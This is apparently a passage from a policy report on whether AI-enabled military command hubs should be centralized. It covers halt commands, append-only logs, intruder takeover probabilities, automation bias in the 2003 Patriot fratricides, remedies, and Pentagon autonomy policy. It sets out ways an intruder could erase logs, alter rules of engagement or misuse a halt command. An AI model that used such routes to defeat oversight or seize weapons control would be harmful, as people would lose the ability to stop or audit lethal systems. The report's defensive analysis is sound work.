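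A center also gives a commander one place to apply the rules of engagement. If the commander forbids strikes within a kilometer of a hospital, the staff can change one setting, and the software will reject any plan that breaks the rule. If forty batteries each keep their own copy of the rules, a battery that misses the update may keep firing under the old rules.

A faulty agent is easier to stop from one place. A commander who can shut down every copy at once doesn't have to reach each local officer while the agents keep working. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects that as people hand more tasks to machines, they won't be able to effectively supervise everything the machines do. If that's right, the ability to stop the machines becomes more important, because they will take many actions that no one has individually approved.

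These advantages depend on having people to monitor the system and read its logs. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, though the sample was small and some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teach its responsible AI guidelines had authority to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February.

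### The case against

An intruder who controls the battle manager also controls its safeguards. The intruder could delete log entries, or change a hospital's location on the map so that the software permits a strike on it. A halt command would be especially useful to an enemy, who could use it to switch off the defenses just before attacking.

A command center is also a target for ordinary weapons. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes a U.S. Army general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts," and Russia has lost several generals there to precision strikes. Centralized systems also tend to reduce the number of people between the top commander and the weapons, as SAGE did when it removed an echelon, and some of those people might have questioned a strange order.

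The case for central oversight is stronger than the case for central tasking, because overseeing a force doesn't require the power to give it orders. A log can receive a copy of every order without being able to send any. If it runs on separate computers, under different staff, and accepts new entries but no deletions, an intruder in the command software can't easily erase the evidence. Someone who seized a center that can only halt weapons could leave the force defenseless but couldn't order an attack on a friendly city. Control of the rules of engagement is harder to separate safely from the power to give orders, because anyone who can loosen the rules holds part of the power to release weapons.

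### Three sites and two kinds of failure

Suppose a force has three command sites. In a war, the enemy destroys or cuts off each site with probability 0.3 and secretly compromises each with probability 0.05, all independently. If any one site can order a strike, the force keeps command unless it loses all three:

$$1-0.3^3=0.973.$$

An intruder needs only one site, and the chance of getting at least one is

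$$1-0.95^3\approx0.143.$$

If two sites must agree, the force needs at least two survivors and the intruder needs at least two compromised sites:

$$3(0.7)^2(0.3)+0.7^3=0.784$$

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95)+0.05^3\approx0.007.$$

Now suppose all three sites run the same software, which has a 0.02 chance of containing a flaw that lets an intruder into all of them. The intruder's chance of success under the two-site rule becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 0.027.

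| Sites that must agree | Force keeps command | Intruder gains command | Intruder gains command, with shared software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.973 | 0.143 | 0.160 |
| Any two | 0.784 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| All three | 0.343 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |

Requiring a second site's approval cuts the intruder's chance of success by about 95 percent if the sites fail independently, and by about 83 percent if they share the flaw. Requiring the third site's approval barely helps when the software is shared, because the common flaw accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Requiring all three approvals also leaves the force unable to give orders about two times in three. Money for a third approval might be better spent on writing different software for one of the sites.

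The force could require two sites to agree on a strike but let any one site call it off. It would then have a 0.973 chance of being able to halt its weapons, while an intruder would have a 0.143 chance of being able to do the same. This arrangement works well when a wrongful strike would be worse than a missed one, as in a tense peacetime crisis, but poorly for a battery facing incoming missiles.

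The assumption of independence may not hold, because one salvo might destroy all three sites and one stolen set of credentials might give access to them all. Three honest sites might also agree on a wrong strike because they share a false track, a case the table omits. A compromised site can also withhold its agreement. The chance that at least two sites are both working and honest is 0.739, compared with the 0.784 in the table.

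Planners may want a fallback rule that lets a lone surviving site command by itself, which brings the force's chance of keeping command back up to 0.973. If destruction and compromise are unrelated, the chance that only one site survives and is compromised is less than 1 percent. But an enemy chooses what to attack, and one that has secretly taken over a site has every reason to bomb the other two. If it can always do so, its chance of gaining command returns to 0.143, the same as without the two-site rule.

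### What RAND and CSIS found

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and six other RAND researchers asked whether AI would favor centralized or decentralized command, quantity or quality, hiding or finding, and cyber offense or cyber defense. They built a conceptual framework for these four contests and made what they call a preliminary assessment. They concluded that the United States should look for ways to use AI with mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which subordinates decide how to act within their commander's intent.

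It is hard to say whether AI favors centralized or decentralized command because it helps both. Good software lets a headquarters follow many more units than its staff could before, but it also lets a captain plan an attack that used to need a headquarters. RAND's conclusion favors decentralized command. That conclusion rests on argument rather than a trial of two command systems, so it's a reasonable guide to what to test but only modest evidence of which system would win.

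Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a study for CSIS, compared three ways to build a military staff around AI agents:

- In the Networked Staff, the usual sections for intelligence, supplies and so on remain, but each is smaller and has its own agent. The agents exchange data, and officers review what they produce.
- In the Relational Staff, rival teams of agents each write a complete plan. A human "switcher," probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses.
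- In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of officers works with a planning agent, and operations agents keep revising the plan as reports come in.

The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini access to more than 200 texts on staff history, sociology, and American and Chinese doctrine. They asked each model to develop the three designs, list their weaknesses, and judge how they would perform against a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and an amphibious landing. Experienced officers then discussed the answers in three workshops of about 10 officers each. The models gave the Adaptive Staff an average rating of 4.39, the Relational Staff 3.90 and the Networked Staff 3.59, and the researchers report that the difference was statistically significant.

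That result is weaker than it sounds. Language models helped develop the designs and then graded them, and none of the staffs fought a simulated battle. The significance test shows that the models' preference was unlikely to be random variation in their answers, but not that the preferred staff would fight better, because repeated answers from three models trained on much the same writing aren't independent opinions. The summary claims that the Adaptive Staff scored highest across all models and scenarios, but the detailed comparison reports that Claude strongly favored the Relational Staff against a landing. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's summary of the study, states that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the team used. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and want years of experiments.

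Jensen and Strohmeyer's discussion of weaknesses is more useful than their scores, because it shows that the highest-scoring design may not be the safest if an agent is compromised. The Relational Staff has the best built-in check on a corrupted agent, because its commander can compare that agent's plan with a rival's. But everything then depends on the switcher, and they warn that China might assassinate or blackmail the few people trained for the job. In the Adaptive Staff, false data could keep circulating through the feedback loops, and commanders might struggle to trace how a recommendation came about.

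### The argument for mission command

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article published by the U.S. Army War College, quotes Army doctrine defining mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution." Subordinates decide within the limits of the commander's stated intent. For example, a company might be ordered to keep a bridge open until noon so that a brigade can cross, and its captain would decide where to put the guns.

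The usual argument for mission command is that forces can keep fighting after losing their command hub. In *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, Kikuchi found that the U.S. Navy and Air Force had both formally adopted it in recent doctrine, although critics had accused both services of too much central control. Kikuchi attributes the change partly to the expectation that China or Russia would attack American command systems, since decentralized forces would be harder to paralyze. In Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns*, RAND researchers predict that a Chinese military that adopted mission command would likewise better withstand American attacks on its command centers.

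Mission command also gives some protection against a hub that is working but compromised. If the captain at the bridge gets a message at ten o'clock to pull out, he has a reason to question it because he knows what the bridge is for. A battery that only receives coordinates has nothing to compare a new order with. The protection works best when the commander explains the intent in person or through a channel that the hub's software can't alter.

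Mission command has drawbacks. RAND warns that it could make Chinese forces behave more aggressively and with less coordination during a crisis, and the same might be true of American forces. Some missions also need central direction. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*, a study of drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, favors control by the mission leader when a mission needs quick adjustments and by command centers when it needs concentrated force.

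Software can weaken mission command without any change in doctrine. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argues in a 2025 thesis, summarized in Air University's *Mission Command*, that AI can strengthen decentralized decisions by giving all subordinate commanders a common picture, which should help them coordinate when they can't reach headquarters. But commanders who decide separately from the same false picture may all make the same mistake, so they need some information of their own as well as the authority to use it.

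### Whether a person's approval is a real check

Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, a U.S. battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

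In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That training made sense against a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, there would have been about 41 false alarms and nine real ones. Operators would have been wrong to trust most of the alarms, even though the software had identified 99.9 percent of the flights correctly.

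A working hub might have saved the Tornado, so the case doesn't show that the battery would have been safer on its own. Because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, the battery reached headquarters by radio through another battery, and its crew lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. The crew didn't have the second source of information or the extra time it needed.

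Experiments have found the same habit of deference in people with much less at stake. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the problems it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same problems. Some students also followed the aid when reliable instruments in front of them showed it was wrong. The students weren't trained crews, but the Patriot operators were, and they had been taught to trust the machine.

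People can also trust machines too little. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that research finds both tendencies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and over-reliance leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course might therefore make over-reliance worse, which matters for a system like Maven that has gained tens of thousands of new users in a year.

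Human approval is a real check when the approver has time, separate evidence and the freedom to refuse. If any of these is missing, approval mostly establishes who is responsible.

### Remedies

**Separate release authority.** One center could assign weapons to targets while another permits them to fire. With the probabilities above, an intruder would compromise both centers with probability 0.0025, but the force would have both available only 49 percent of the time. Giving each center one backup raises the probability that the force can perform both functions to 0.828, and the probability that an intruder can to about 0.010. These results are similar to those from requiring two sites out of three. But because the two centers do different jobs, engineers have a natural reason to write different software for them, which is an advantage over the two-of-three rule. The remedy fails if both centers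 rely on the same track.

**Giving approvers their own sensor data** would have helped most in the Patriot cases, and it is the best of these remedies against a false picture, but an enemy may be able to block the second source. In a fictional scenario in Military Strategy Magazine, software classifies a drone swarm as hostile with 98.7 percent confidence and recommends lethal fire. The officer in charge asks the ground unit in the area for confirmation, but jamming has cut it off. Commanders need to decide beforehand what to do when no answer comes. If silence counts as consent, an intruder only has to jam the radio, but if it means holding fire, a real attack may get through. Holding fire is probably the better rule near a border in peacetime and a worse one for a ship under attack.

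**Rival applications.** A second application from another company can expose a corrupted one if it has its own data and the commander sees both answers. The Air Force's trials showed that a battle manager can swap tools from different suppliers, but those tools still shared the orchestrator that connected them. Pentagon policy also discourages building rival applications. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that rules in force since September 8, 2026, direct programs to reuse existing software before developing anything new. Reuse saves money, and code that many teams have examined may have fewer flaws, but any flaw that remains will be in more places. In the example, the chance would be smaller than 0.02 but the consequences would be worse. The same rules require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions and require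 teams to record which models they used, so investigators could at least find the programs that had used a faulty model.

**Units able to refuse.** Jensen and Strohmeyer cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that people in the field can prevent escalation. American service members must already refuse clearly unlawful orders. But a false order will usually look lawful, so units also need a quick way to ask for confirmation and commanders who don't punish them for asking. Too much refusal would also be dangerous, because an intruder who sent a few obviously false orders might lead units to doubt genuine ones.

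This remedy will also cover less of the force as drones replace crews, because a drone can refuse only the orders it was programmed to refuse. The Pentagon is now putting its drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo calls for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission is mostly to build and sustain uncrewed systems quickly, so it isn't clear whether it would direct drones in battle. Even if it doesn't, a common supplier of the drones' software would be a place from which someone could seize control of them.

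If crews suspect the data network, they can go back to radios and code words. It is harder to send a false order to thousands of cockpits at once by voice than by data message. But voice is slow, and forces that struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day could not have directed all of those attacks that way. Software can also imitate a voice, so the code words would have to come from outside the network. Somebody also has to decide to switch while the screens still look normal. Exercises that include a working hub sending false orders would teach crews when to switch, and would be cheap compared with most of what the Pentagon buys for these systems.

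None of these remedies is enough by itself. Separate sensors for approvers and different software for the release center probably help the most, because they address the shared data and shared flaws that make the other checks fail together.

### American policy on autonomy in weapons

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last revised it on January 25, 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who explained the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

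The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires developers to meet certain conditions. According to Senator Ruben Gallego, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), these include that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow someone to terminate their use, and be suitably robust against manipulation by an enemy. The last two directly address halting a weapon and resisting a takeover. Breaking Defense adds that the 2023 revision gave officials a flowchart of the decisions a program must pass through and set up a working group to oversee the process.

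On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new version, so the 2023 directive is apparently still in force.

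NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine. The revision treats systems in which a person initiates each action as current practice and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It says future wars may require completely autonomous systems but acknowledges that these raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine and the official's statement may both be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine a possible future.

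A command hub doesn't fit easily under Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. The directive clearly covers a missile that picks its own target, but it may not cover a program that ranks targets for a person to approve, even if that person always approves the first one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system and change its definition of autonomous weapons to match. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter wording to a new framework. CSIS's proposal would do more to reduce the danger from hubs, because developers would have to show that both the weapon and the software that chooses its targets can withstand manipulation. It would also put a lot of ordinary planning software through weapons review, so the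 Pentagon would need to limit the requirement to programs that can change a target, assign a weapon or send an order.
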